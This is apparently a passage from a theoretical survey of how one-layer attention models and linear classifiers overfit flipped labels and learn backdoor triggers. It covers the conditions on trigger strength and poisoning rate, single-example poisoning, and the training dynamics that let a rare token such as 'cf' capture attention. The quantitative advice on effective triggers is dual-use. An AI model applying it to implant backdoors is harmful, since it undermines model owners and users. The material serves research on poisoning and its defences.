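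The test accuracies are not evidence of a delay. With the ν used in these runs, a model with uniform attention would already classify about 89% of new sequences correctly in the first row and nearly all of them in the other two. A model that attended only to the relevant token would classify more than 99.9% correctly in the first row. The trained model reached 87% there, which means its attention learned nothing useful about new sequences.

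Sakamoto and Sato also trained a full one-layer encoder, with feed-forward layers, normalisation and skip connections, on the same data. It fitted all the training labels in all three settings, including the one with the strong signal. Test accuracy was 0.49, 0.99 and 1.0. In the middle setting, attention in a mislabelled sequence moved to the confusing token faster than in the simple model.

### A different threshold when the output vector is trained

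In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) train the output vector together with the attention weights, both from zero. They prove that, with a suitable step size, two gradient steps are enough for benign overfitting if SNR² is at least of order 1/n. After those two steps, nearly all attention in mislabelled sequences goes to the noise tokens. In sequences of two tokens, the noise token provably gets at least 97% of it. Below the SNR threshold, the smallest weights that fit every label do badly on new data.

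This looks like the reverse of Sakamoto and Sato's result, in which benign overfitting occurs when SNR² is below 1/n. The output vector probably explains most of the difference. A trainable output vector can give a noise token whatever score a wrong label requires, so the model can fit flipped labels even when the signal is strong, as the one-layer encoder did. But a trainable output vector also has to learn the class signal from the training data, and when that signal is weak, the vector can fit the labels through noise instead. Sakamoto and Sato's ν contains the signal from the start. The two papers also study different solutions, since Magen and colleagues' negative result is about the smallest weights that fit the data, not a particular point in gradient descent.

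### Flipped labels in pretrained models

In a test on real data, Sakamoto and Sato took pretrained BERT and vision transformer models and trained a classification layer on correct labels. They then reinitialised the last layer's attention weights and trained only those for 2,000 epochs on separate data with 10% of the labels flipped. They could not control the SNR, so they varied the number of training examples, n. With fewer examples, n·SNR² is smaller and the model should fit the wrong labels more closely.

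On CIFAR-10, training loss rose from 0.00 with 20 examples to 0.07 with 200 and 0.12 with 1,000, while test accuracy stayed between 95% and 96%. TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, behaved similarly. On AG-news, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the model fitted the labels at every size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000. With correct labels, accuracy at the largest size was 85.5%, so the wrong labels caused most of the loss in accuracy. On a small set of breast scans, the model did not fully fit even correct labels.

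The [CLS] token's highest attention weight rose during training on all six datasets. Its attention tended to focus on a single token only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a set of chest X-rays. On the other four, attention often remained spread over several tokens, so the theorem's result that attention selects one token is at best an approximation for those models.

Fine-tuning more of the model can leave attention largely unchanged. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels reduced the sentiment accuracy of the language model Qwen2 from 94% to 58%, but the ranking of tokens by attention changed only slightly. That comparison averages over all heads and positions, which can hide a change in a few heads. It also uses evaluation texts, whereas the theorem predicts unusual attention in the mislabelled training sequences.

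### What a trigger adds

In Wang and Arora's data, all poisoned sequences with the same target label contain the same trigger vector, which is α times as long as the class signal. The model therefore no longer has to memorise each of these sequences by the noise in that sequence.

The growth rates in Sakamoto and Sato's analysis give a rough estimate of the difference. If the attacker has a single target class, a share β of the sequences raises the trigger's logit in proportion to βα²‖μ‖². Memorised noise contributes σ²d/n, as before. The ratio of the two is βα² · n·SNR². For 1,000 sequences, a poisoning rate of 1% and a trigger strength of 2, this ratio is 40·SNR², so the shared trigger outweighs memorised noise if SNR² is well above 1/40. This estimate ignores constants and differences in token scores.

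A strong class signal stops attention from fitting random label errors, but it doesn't stop attention from learning to focus on a trigger. To fit a random error, W has to lower the logit of a relevant token whose signal vector also appears in many correctly labelled sequences. With a trigger, W can leave that logit unchanged and give the trigger a higher one. The trigger's score is also much larger than a confusing token's (20 times as large with α = 2 and ρ = 0.1), so attention can move to the trigger from the first steps, before the relevant token has lost its influence.

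Overfitting to random errors can be benign because the memorised noise does not recur in new inputs. But when the attacker inserts a trigger into a new input, W raises the trigger's logit just as it did in training. If the trigger is too weak or too rare, the model may fit every poisoned label by memorising noise and still have no working backdoor.

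## When a trigger provably captures attention

Wang and Arora's theorem gives conditions under which training a one-layer attention model on poisoned data with gradient descent produces a working backdoor. The trigger must be strong enough to compete with the signal of the true class, and the poisoned sequences must be rare enough that the model still learns that signal. Models without attention can carry backdoors too, so recent proofs about linear classifiers help show which of these conditions are specific to attention.

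### Clean and poisoned sequences

Each input is a sequence of T token vectors, and its true class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A relevant token is the signal vector of the true class, μ₊₁ or μ₋₁, plus Gaussian noise. All other tokens are noise alone. The fraction of relevant tokens, ζ_R, can range from 1/T to (T − 1)/T. The data contain no confusing tokens like those in Sakamoto and Sato's model, so only noise can support the wrong label in a clean sequence.

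To poison a sequence, the attacker replaces some of its irrelevant tokens with a trigger and changes the label from y to −y. Each target label has its own trigger vector, μ̃₊₁ or μ̃₋₁, with the same norm as the class signals. The attacker inserts the vector for the new label, multiplied by the trigger strength α. Trigger tokens make up a fraction ζ_P of each poisoned sequence, and poisoned sequences make up a fraction β of the training set.

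In the film-review example, this attacker would also put a second string, such as "mn", into positive reviews and relabel those reviews as negative. Unlike the relevant tokens, the trigger has no noise of its own.

The strength α is easier to interpret for images than for text. An attacker can make an image patch brighter, but the model's embedding determines a string's vector. To poison text, the attacker can choose a different string or repeat the same one, and repeating it raises ζ_P rather than α.

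### Only the prediction token changes

In Wang and Arora's loss function, the prediction token p is the only quantity that depends on the training step. The query-key matrix W and the output vector ν stay fixed. The four-token example earlier did the reverse and trained W with p fixed, but the two procedures are closely related. With W fixed, one training example with label y changes p by

Δp = η · g · y · W Σ_t s_t (γ_t − f) x_t.

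The query is q = Wᵀp, so the logit of a token with vector x changes by

η · g · y · (Wx) · Σ_t s_t (γ_t − f) Wx_t.

This is the earlier rule with every token vector multiplied by W. If W is orthogonal, it preserves lengths and angles, so the dot products stay the same. Attention then moves exactly as it did when W was trained and p had length 1. But if W maps the trigger vector to zero, no change in p can raise the trigger's logit.

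The theorem is therefore about the query. The query-key weights W are the same before and after training, even though the backdoor works. Tarzanagh and colleagues' equivalence between training p and training W extends the result to a model that trains W for one fixed query. In a full transformer, each position has its own query, which depends on the input, and the same W serves all of them. The theorem doesn't show that training W would increase attention to the trigger there.

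### What the theorem guarantees

Choose a small number δ. If the conditions hold and training runs for enough steps, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. The model gives every training sequence its training label, including the flipped ones.
2. It misclassifies a new clean sequence with probability at most δ.
3. It gives a new sequence that contains the trigger its true label with probability at most δ. With only two labels, the attack success rate is then at least 1 − δ.

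The second and third statements also depend on the path p takes from its starting point during training. Many values of p fit the training labels, including some that memorise noise instead of learning the trigger, and the path determines which one training reaches. The guarantee of a working backdoor therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on what the attacker inserts.

The conditions on the attack are a lower bound on the trigger strength α and an upper bound on the poisoning rate β. The minimum strength rises as poisoned sequences become rarer and as relevant tokens outnumber trigger tokens by more. The maximum poisoning rate falls as the trigger gets stronger or takes up more of the sequence, and it can also fall as sequences get longer.

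Wang and Arora give an example that meets both bounds. The numbers of relevant and trigger tokens are of the same order, the strength α grows in proportion to T, and the poisoning rate β shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the required strength and cuts the poisoning rate to a quarter, so βα² stays constant. The bounds are sufficient conditions, so an attack that violates them may still work.

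### Why the trigger must be strong but not dominant

The first gradient step shows roughly where the two bounds come from. Suppose that the signal and trigger vectors are orthogonal and the class signals have length 1. Let ν score each signal as +1 or −1 according to its class, and each trigger as α in the direction of its target label. Leave out the noise, take an orthogonal W and start from uniform attention. Averaged over the training set, the first step then changes the logits by the following amounts, times the step size:

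relevant token: ½ [(1 − β) g_c ζ_R (1 − ζ_R) − β g_p ζ_R (1 − ζ_R + αζ_P)]

trigger: ½ β g_p α² ζ_P [α(1 − ζ_P) + ζ_R]

Here g_c and g_p are the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong label on clean and poisoned sequences. The factor ½ appears because each class has its own vectors and supplies half the data.

If the trigger is strong, its logit rises roughly in proportion to βα³ζ_P. One factor of α comes from the trigger's score and the other two from its length. The trigger's logit rises faster than the relevant token's when βα³ζ_P is larger than about ζ_R, so a small β requires a strong trigger.

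The relevant token loses attention in poisoned sequences, and the term αζ_P makes the drop larger. A strong trigger moves the average score toward the attacker's label, which leaves the relevant token further below that average. If the token fractions are small and g_c and g_p are similar, the relevant token still gains attention overall as long as β(2 + αζ_P) is less than about 1. Above that value, the poisoned sequences cause a net loss of attention to the tokens the model needs for clean inputs. Wang and Arora's example is well within both limits, since βα³ is of order T and βα is of order 1/T.

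This calculation covers one step and ignores noise. For the rest of training, let a be the relevant token's logit and b the trigger's logit divided by α. Without noise, a triggered sequence gets the attacker's label when

α ζ_P exp(αb) > ζ_R exp(a).

If the sequence has equal numbers of relevant and trigger tokens and α is 1, the trigger needs a higher logit than the relevant token to capture attention. If α is 4, it can do so with a lower logit, because its score is four times as large. A complete proof has to show that the trained query's a is large enough for attention to focus on the relevant tokens in clean sequences, that the trigger still satisfies the inequality, and that any noise the query has learned from individual training sequences hardly affects new ones.

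### Three simulated attacks

Wang and Arora ran the model on synthetic data with one relevant token per sequence and one trigger token in each poisoned sequence. The table compares their results with the first-step changes calculated from the formulas above for eight tokens without noise.

| α | β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered inputs | First change in trigger's logit | First change in relevant token's logit |
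|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.148 | +0.020 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.003 | +0.020 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.691 | 0.0 | +0.591 | +0.001 |

*Accuracy on triggered inputs counts the true label as correct, so 0.0 means that every attack succeeded. The logit changes scale with the step size.*

With the weak trigger, the relevant token's logit rises about six times as fast as the trigger's, and the trained model ignored the trigger completely. At the higher poisoning rate, the relevant token gains almost nothing in the first step, and the trained model misclassified 31% of clean inputs, compared with 50% for random guessing. For α = 4, the limit on β is close to 0.4 according to the formulas, so this run is near the point where the relevant token would start to lose attention.

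An accuracy of 0.0 on triggered inputs doesn't prove that attention selected the trigger. With α = 4 and the scores assumed here, uniform attention gives the attacker's label even before training, as in the four-token example with α = 2. The run with α = 1 is more informative about attention because the two scores cancel under uniform attention, so the prediction depends on which token gains more attention. The runs show three kinds of outcome, but not where the outcome changes from one kind to another, because none has a strength between 1 and 4 or a poisoning rate between 0.1 and 0.4.

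### Trigger strength in training and at test

A stronger training trigger can produce a weaker attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples of the negative class and relabels them positive. The training trigger varies in strength, but the test trigger does not. Flynn and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can edit training images freely but can only put a sticker of limited size on a real stop sign.

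They prove that attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger up to a peak and then falls. For a squared-error loss, and a trigger nearly orthogonal to the class signal, the average weight that the classifier learns in the trigger's direction is close to

Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive and depend on the data and the poisoning rate. A weak trigger barely affects the classifier. A very strong one needs only a small weight to get the poisoned training examples right, and once they are right there is little reason for the weight to grow. The same weight does little for a weaker trigger at test time.

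Take a least-squares classifier with unlimited data, negligible regularisation and noise of variance 1 in every direction. The class signal has length 1, the trigger is orthogonal to it, and β is 0.05. The formula then has A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975:

| Training strength | Weight in trigger's direction | Average output, test strength 3 | Average output, test strength as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
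| 1 | 0.069 | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | +0.02 | +0.27 |
| 20 | 0.071 | −0.27 | +0.93 |

*Outputs are for triggered examples of the negative class. A positive average means that more than half get the attacker's label.*

With a test strength of 3, the attack succeeds more than half the time only near the peak. If the attacker reuses the training strength at test time, success keeps rising. Wang and Arora's theorem concerns the second case, because their test inputs contain the same trigger tokens as the poisoned training sequences. It therefore does not conflict with the peak seen at a test strength of 3.

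The peak also appears outside linear models. Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image model without attention, on two classes of CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the data with a small square in one corner and kept the trigger strength at test time at 0.5. Over 25 runs, attack success peaked at a moderate trigger strength in training.

A similar effect is likely in attention, although none of these papers tests it. In the max-margin solution for the four-token example, the trigger's logit is 2 and the relevant token's is 1. A token's logit is proportional to the length of its vector, so a trigger less than half as strong at test time as in training has a lower logit than the relevant token. As the query grows during training, attention in a sequence with such a weak trigger moves to the relevant token, and the backdoor fails. This matters most for images, where trigger strength can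 differ between training and test.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse linear classifiers with the same trigger strength in training and at test. When poisoned examples are rare, attack success rises with α but levels off below 100%, for example at about 98.5% if noise limits clean accuracy to 93%. The clean examples keep the classifier sensitive to the class signal, so noise in that direction makes it assign a few triggered inputs to their true class. Softmax attention could avoid this limit because a trigger with a high logit takes attention away from the relevant token, whose signal and noise then hardly affect the output.

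### How few poisoned examples are enough

A simple argument bounds the failure rate of a backdoor in any model. If a share β of the data is poisoned and the model's average error on all the data is ε, its error on the poisoned part is at most ε/β. With an error of 0.1% and a poisoning rate of 1%, at most 10% of triggered inputs fail to activate the backdoor. With one poisoned example in 1,000, the same error gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that several earlier theorems have this weakness because their bounds scale with 1/β.

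They prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their attacker picks a random direction and adds one training example of length r in that direction, with the target label. The example contains no ordinary features at all. For a linear classifier with a hinge loss, which ignores examples classified correctly with an output beyond 1, the attack is certain to work if

r > ½ (ncR + √(n²c²R² + 4/C)).

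The n training examples each have norm at most R, and c is the largest absolute cosine between any of them and the attacker's direction. The constant C sets how strongly training penalizes errors relative to large weights.

If the classifier's output on the poisoned example is below 1, that example adds Cr² to its own output, and the clean examples subtract at most CncRr. When r is above the bound, the difference exceeds 1, so the trained classifier must output at least 1 on the poisoned example. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to an input. If clean outputs never go below −B, adding B times the vector raises every output to at least 0, and the classifier predicts the target label.

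The required length can be very large. With 1,000 examples of length at most 1, c = 0.1 and C = 1, r has to be about 100. A random direction in 2,000 dimensions has a cosine below 0.1 with all 1,000 examples in about 99% of draws. A simple check would catch an example 100 times as long as any other, but Peinemann and colleagues do not analyze detection. In their experiments, which include a spam dataset and CIFAR-10, much shorter examples gave an attack success rate of 100%.

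The proof also extends to neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The layers must be wide enough, and training must not move the weights too far from their random starting values. These networks have no bias terms, so multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. Once the network has learned a positive output for the poisoned example, the attacker can add such a large multiple of that example to another input that the original input hardly affects the output. This method would not carry over directly to most transformers, because they rescale token vectors between layers.

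Wang and Arora's theorem is compatible with these results. It also requires a stronger trigger as the poisoning rate falls, and it sets no minimum for β that applies to every α. Their model differs in that the attacker can only replace some tokens in an ordinary sequence, so the remaining tokens are still evidence for the true class.

How fast the required strength rises as β shrinks depends on whether the model can build a detector for the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's linear classifier, the strength needed for a given attack success rate grows in proportion to β^(−1/2) for small β, so an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. They compare this classifier with a model with an extra unit that squares the input's component in a chosen direction. When that direction matches the trigger, the required strength grows only as β^(−1/4), and the same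 attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

The gain comes from the squared unit's stronger dependence on the trigger's strength, α. Training gives the unit a weight proportional to βα², and the trigger then produces a squared feature of size α². The total effect is therefore proportional to βα⁴, compared with βα² in the linear classifier. In the paper's model of two MNIST digits, with 1% of one digit poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared unit and 15% without it. The main proof uses a unit whose direction was set by hand. When gradient descent trained the direction instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60–95% of the maximum.

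Attention can use the trigger's length in a similar way. In the one-step calculation above, the trigger's logit rises in proportion to βα³, and its score multiplies the effect on the output by another factor of α, which again gives βα⁴. The comparison holds only early in training, while the model is still unsure about the poisoned sequences. In Wang and Arora's example, where βα² is constant, the strength rises faster than estimated here, but the example is one case covered by their proof, not the weakest trigger that would work.

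### Rare directions and clean accuracy

In all of the linear theories, triggers work best in directions where clean data vary little. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for the squared-error loss, the most effective trigger lies in the direction where the data vary least. Clean examples then do little to keep the classifier's weight in that direction small. Seddik and Seddik's formula is consistent with this, since a trigger must be twice as strong in a direction with twice the standard deviation, although they state the opposite when discussing the formula.

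A direction that clean data never use, such as an image pixel that is always black, is even better for the attacker. In the one-poison proof, c is then zero and the required length falls from 100 to just over 1. Peinemann and colleagues also show that, in this case, the poisoned linear classifier gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as it would without the poisoned example. Its weights split into one part for the ordinary task and another for the trigger, and clean inputs never activate the trigger part. Rare strings such as "cf" are probably effective triggers in text for a similar reason.

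The split is less clear-cut when poisoned examples keep the features of their true class, as they do in the attention model and in Flynn and colleagues' data. These examples pair the class signal with the wrong label. In the linear case, training on them weakens the model's response to that signal, but a stronger trigger reduces the damage because it accounts for the flipped labels. Clean accuracy therefore rises with the strength of the training trigger.

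That rise occurs because a finite training set leaves random errors in the classifier's weights, and a larger class weight reduces their relative effect. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, which had about a third as many input dimensions as examples, these errors accounted for almost 20% of the variance in the classifier's output. With unlimited data, a larger class weight would scale signal and noise together and leave accuracy almost unchanged.

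Wang and Arora's condition permits fewer poisoned sequences as the trigger gets stronger, but a very strong trigger could do less harm to clean accuracy than a moderate one, at least in the first training step. In the one-step calculation with eight tokens, a poisoned sequence lowers the relevant token's logit by 0.063 when α is 1, 0.070 when α is 4 and only 0.036 when α is 20. The model already gives a very strong trigger the attacker's label with high confidence, so the sequence has little effect on training. The upper bound on β may therefore be stricter than necessary for such triggers. The drop in clean accuracy to 0.691 does not test this, because that run raised β and kept α at 4.

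## What changes when the whole model is trained

Wang and Arora fixed the trigger's score in advance, but in an ordinary training run the output layer must learn what "cf" predicts while the attention weights are changing. Several papers analyse training in which attention and the token scores change together or in turn. None of them uses poisoned data, so any conclusions drawn from them about triggers are predictions.

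### How uniform attention breaks a circular dependence

Attention and the output layer each seem to need the other to go first. The push on a token's attention logit is g · y · s_t (γ_t − f). If every token has the same score, γ_t equals f everywhere and no logit moves, so attention can't favour the trigger until the trigger's score differs from the others. When ν is trainable, one example changes it by

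Δν = η · g · y · Σ_t s_t x_t.

The trigger's vector enters this sum with weight s_t. If the trigger gets almost no attention, its score hardly changes.

Training escapes because attention usually starts close to uniform. When all weights are zero, each of the T tokens gets 1/T of the attention. The first step then gives the trigger a score without changing any logit, and the second step can use that score.

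The four-token example can be repeated with a trigger strength α of 2, a poisoning rate β of 0.1 and a step size of 1, but with ν starting at zero. All outputs are 0, so g is 0.5. The first step gives the relevant token a score of (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10. It gives the trigger a score of −0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 2² = −0.05, which favors the attacker.

| | Fixed output vector | Trained output vector |
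|---|---|---|
| Size of trigger's score relative to relevant token's | 2 | 0.5 |
| First change in trigger's logit | +0.077 | +0.003 |
| First change in relevant token's logit | +0.060 | +0.007 |

*With a trained output vector, the logits first change in the second step.*

When ν was fixed, the trigger's logit rose faster than the relevant token's, and its score was α times as large. When the whole model is trained, the relevant token's logit rises faster. After one step, the ratio of the trigger's score to the relevant token's is βα²/(1 − 2β), which falls to 0.04 when 1% of the data are poisoned. Fixing ν therefore gets the direction of the trigger's score right but greatly overstates its size when poisoned examples are rare. The trigger's disadvantage shrinks in later steps because the model still misclassifies the poisoned sequences, which keep strengthening the trigger's score.

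In this noise-free example, a large enough trigger score would produce the attacker's label even under uniform attention, so attack success could rise before attention shifts much.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how the feedback between the two layers develops. Each input in their task is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries, and the correct answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. Let w measure how far the output weights have aligned with that function, and let Δ be the last position's attention logit minus the others'. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

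dw/dt = (1 + Δ)/τ and dΔ/dt = w/τ, where τ = T√d.

The solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and Δ = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At first w grows in proportion to time and Δ in proportion to time squared, so when w is 0.1, Δ is only 0.005. Each then speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply after a long plateau. In simulations, the plateau's length was roughly proportional to T√d. A two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the most widely used optimiser for transformers, behaved similarly, though with different exponents. Plain stochastic gradient descent took much longer.

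When the relevant vector appeared B times in a sequence, the plateau was about B times shorter. This suggests that repeating "cf" within each poisoned review would speed up the shift of attention. Zucchet and colleagues also used one identical vector as the relevant one in a share p of the sequences, which divides the plateau's length by about √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With 768 dimensions, the divisor is 2.9 when p is 10% but only 1.03 when p is 1%. An unchanging trigger should therefore attract attention sooner than a varying one, but the benefit should nearly vanish at low poisoning rates. The analogy is imperfect because their repeated vector follows the same rule as all the others, whereas a trigger contradicts the rest of the text.

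*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that two gradient steps can be enough for attention to pick out tokens that carry a weak and rare signal. For long sequences, a linear classifier needs a much stronger signal to reach perfect accuracy.

### Two formal languages, two apparent orders

Proofs about two simple string-classification tasks seem to disagree about which layer learns first.

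Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, studied "even pairs", the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of the pairs "ab" and "ba" combined, which is equivalent to checking whether the first and last letters match. They trained attention and a linear output layer together and found that training has two phases. Attention first grows rapidly until a linear layer could separate the two classes. It then barely changes, while the output weights keep growing logarithmically with training time.

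Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a task much closer to detecting a trigger, which is deciding whether a string contains a particular symbol. The model has to learn which of d symbols matters. The ideal solution gives that symbol a score of 2 and nearly all the attention whenever it occurs, gives every other symbol a score of 0, and subtracts 1 from the total. The output is then +1 if the string contains the symbol and −1 if it doesn't.

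In their runs with 50 symbols, the output layer separated the target symbol from the others first. The target's lead in attention share reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. To test whether the order mattered, they also trained the layers separately:

| Training plan | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 |
| One attention step, then output layer | 0.76 |
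| One output step, then one attention step | 1.00 |
| Both layers together | 1.00 |

They prove that each of the first three plans fails for at least one target symbol, meaning its error can't be made arbitrarily small. The proof for the third plan assumes that attention starts out uniform. Training the output layer for one step, then attention for one step, then the output layer again succeeds for every target. The attention step has to be huge because the output layer provides only a weak signal after one update. With 50 symbols, a first step size of 10 and a target error of 0.01, the theorem requires an attention step size of about 51,000.

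The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the score of the first token grows in proportion to time, while the differences between attention logits grow in proportion to time squared, so the output layer changes first in even pairs too. Their training set includes single-letter strings, which are always positive. The only letter in each gets all the attention, so the output layer can learn from these strings without any change in attention. When Han and Ghoshdastidar reran even pairs, the output layer led only briefly, and attention levelled off before the output layer did.

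Several differences could explain why attention finishes early in one task and not in the other:

| | Even pairs | Symbol detection |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the label | Whether two letters match | Whether one symbol occurs |
| String length | At most 6 or 10 in experiments | No upper limit |
| Starting weights in the proofs | Zero | Zero |
| Loss | Logistic | Squared |
| Accuracy with output layer only | 0.50 | 0.86 |

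The task is probably the most important cause of the difference between the two proofs. The output layer can't solve the even pairs task under a fixed attention pattern, so it depends on attention from very early in training, whereas it can learn much of symbol detection alone. The loss affects when the output layer stops changing. Squared error sets a target score of 2, but logistic loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow, so under logistic loss the output weights never settle. Huang and colleagues also reduce the attention layer's step size after the first phase, which helps keep attention still. The starting weights can't explain the difference because they are the same in both proofs.

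Whether attention needs to change depends on string length. Under uniform attention, a symbol that occurs once in a string of m symbols contributes 1/m of its score. To produce the ideal output, its score would have to be 2m, which varies with the length of the string. With a logistic loss and a limit on length, however, one very large score could classify every string correctly without any change in attention.

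Both papers predict that a rare trigger's score will change before its attention weight does. Based on the symbol-detection task, attention should also shift more when texts vary widely in length. Short poisoned texts should matter most at the start of training because, when attention is uniform, "cf" gets half of it in "dull cf" but only 1/200 in a 200-token review. Neither task tests rarity, since the target symbol occurs in half of Han and Ghoshdastidar's strings and nothing else in a string is evidence for the opposite label.

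The order may also matter less in large pretrained models. Han and Ghoshdastidar also tested a task that required two symbols to be present, using a model with four heads and random output weights. Training attention alone reached an accuracy of 0.94. They suggest that some heads favoured a target symbol by chance from the start, which gave attention a useful signal immediately. If so, a pretrained model, whose many heads already give "cf" some value vector, could begin shifting attention in the first steps of fine-tuning.

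### Frequent tokens come first in natural text

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analyse models with several attention layers that learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. All the weights start very small and train together. Early in training, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrix in proportion to the square of the number of steps, and the query-key matrix in proportion to the fourth power of the number of steps.

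These powers extend the circular dependence to one more layer. The value matrix grows at a rate set by the output matrix, and the query-key matrix grows at a rate set by the product of the output and value matrices, so attention can't develop until both have grown.

The formulas also weight tokens by frequency, so a token that is 100 times rarer has associations 100 times weaker in the output matrix, even if it predicts the next word just as reliably. The formulas therefore predict that when a language model is trained from scratch on poisoned text, a rare trigger will affect the query-key weights very late in training.

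The theory's predictions matched the weights of a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The cosine similarity between each type of weight matrix and its predicted form was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Im and colleagues also found strong agreement early in the training of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with feed-forward layers, except in its first-layer attention weights. But they limited the small model's vocabulary to the 3,000 most frequent words, which would exclude a string like "cf".

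*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens after this early phase in a one-layer model. The embeddings and output weights first align along a single direction while attention barely changes. Attention then grows exponentially and focuses on the most frequent token. This growth changes the embeddings in a way that weakens the focus. Rarer tokens acquire their own directions only after this weakening, and they start a new cycle. Experiments on two collections of real text showed the same cycles.

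For a backdoor, this theory predicts that attention will go to common tokens first and reach the trigger only in a later cycle. It doesn't predict whether attention would reach a perfectly predictive trigger sooner, because every token in Chen and colleagues' artificial data has the same tendency to be followed by a copy of itself. Rare tokens therefore differ from common ones in frequency but not in how strongly they influence what follows.

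### How trained embeddings select important tokens

A trigger can also gain its score through its own embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, keep ν fixed but train the embeddings and the prediction token p, with random starting values for both. For a token that occurs once in an example, the embedding changes by

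ΔE = η · g · y · s_t [ν + (γ_t − f) p].

The first term changes the token's score, and the second changes its attention logit. At the start all scores are close to zero, so the second term is almost zero and the score changes first here as well. Because each token has its own embedding, "cf" can gain both a score and attention without any change in W.

After one step, each token's score is roughly proportional to its signed frequency, which is its occurrences in positive texts minus its occurrences in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose the 1,000 film reviews have 200 tokens each. "cf" occurs ten times, always in reviews labelled positive, so its signed frequency is 10/200,000, or 0.00005. If "excellent" occurs 150 times in positive reviews and 30 times in negative ones, its signed frequency is 0.0006. "Excellent" therefore gets about 12 times the score of "cf",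 even though it predicts the label less reliably.

Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train p for a very long time. They assume that each text contains exactly one token that occurs only with its label, and that every other token is balanced between the labels. If the direction of p converges, attention selects all of these perfectly predictive tokens, and p has the widest possible margin for the tokens it selects. Attention may also select some irrelevant tokens unless further conditions hold.

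Rarity does no harm in this theorem because the first step is very large. The theorem requires a step size of at least 4n²T² for n texts of T tokens, so even a token that occurs once gets a score of about 2nT, or about 400,000 for the film reviews.

Together, these results predict that attention to a rare, perfectly predictive trigger will grow slowly at first and eventually select it. The eventual selection is less certain because a poisoned review breaks the theorem's assumption by containing two informative tokens that disagree. "Dull" still points to the negative class, while "cf" points to the positive one.

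Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of one-layer and two-layer models on film and Yelp reviews. Tokens that occurred mostly with one label ended up with strong scores and high attention logits, much as the theory suggests. However, the researchers had removed every token that occurred fewer than 50 times, which would have excluded a trigger inserted into ten reviews. Measurements of embeddings in poisoned models are a more direct test.

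### Sign gradient descent removes the penalty for rarity

In all these theories, the model learns a rare token slowly because the token contributes little to the average gradient. Sign gradient descent moves every weight up or down by the same amount, regardless of the gradient's size. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a simpler stand-in for Adam.

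Each of their inputs has two patches. One contains a signal that always matches the label, and the other contains strong random noise in a small subset of its entries. The value, query and key weights all train, while the final linear layer stays fixed. In a run on synthetic data, training went through four stages:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The value weights begin to fit the noise in individual examples; queries and keys barely move |
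| 2–10 | Within each query-key unit, the responses to an example's noise come to have the same sign |
| 10–40 | The sum of these responses over all examples sets the sign of the response to the signal |
| 40–2,000 | Noise patches stop attending to signal patches, and remaining noise responses of the opposite sign flip |

Attention stays almost evenly split through the first three stages. The theorem shows that it then ends up almost entirely on the noise patch in the training examples. The model fits the training labels quickly but has a high loss on new data. Li and colleagues point out that a high loss doesn't always mean many wrong predictions, and that the error rate depends on the size of the starting weights.

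The noise dominates even though the signal is a perfect predictor present in every example. One update changes the model's response to a vector by the step size times the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. This sum is larger for the noise, which has many nonzero entries, than for the signal, which has only one. Taking only the sign of the gradient also removes the advantage that a signal shared by every example has under ordinary gradient descent.

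This predicts much faster learning for a trigger with its own embedding. With a poisoning rate of 1% and batches of 32 examples, just over a quarter of batches contain "cf". In each of those batches, every entry of the "cf" embedding with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step, as it would for a common word. The score of "cf" could then become useful to attention early in training, even though the token is rare.

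The same property also makes it easier for the model to memorise the noise in each poisoned text instead of learning the trigger. A trigger should be easier to learn despite this noise if its vector is spread over many entries. In 768 dimensions, a vector of length 1 with equal entries produces a response about 28 times as large per update as one with a single nonzero entry, whereas the two responses are equal under ordinary gradient descent.

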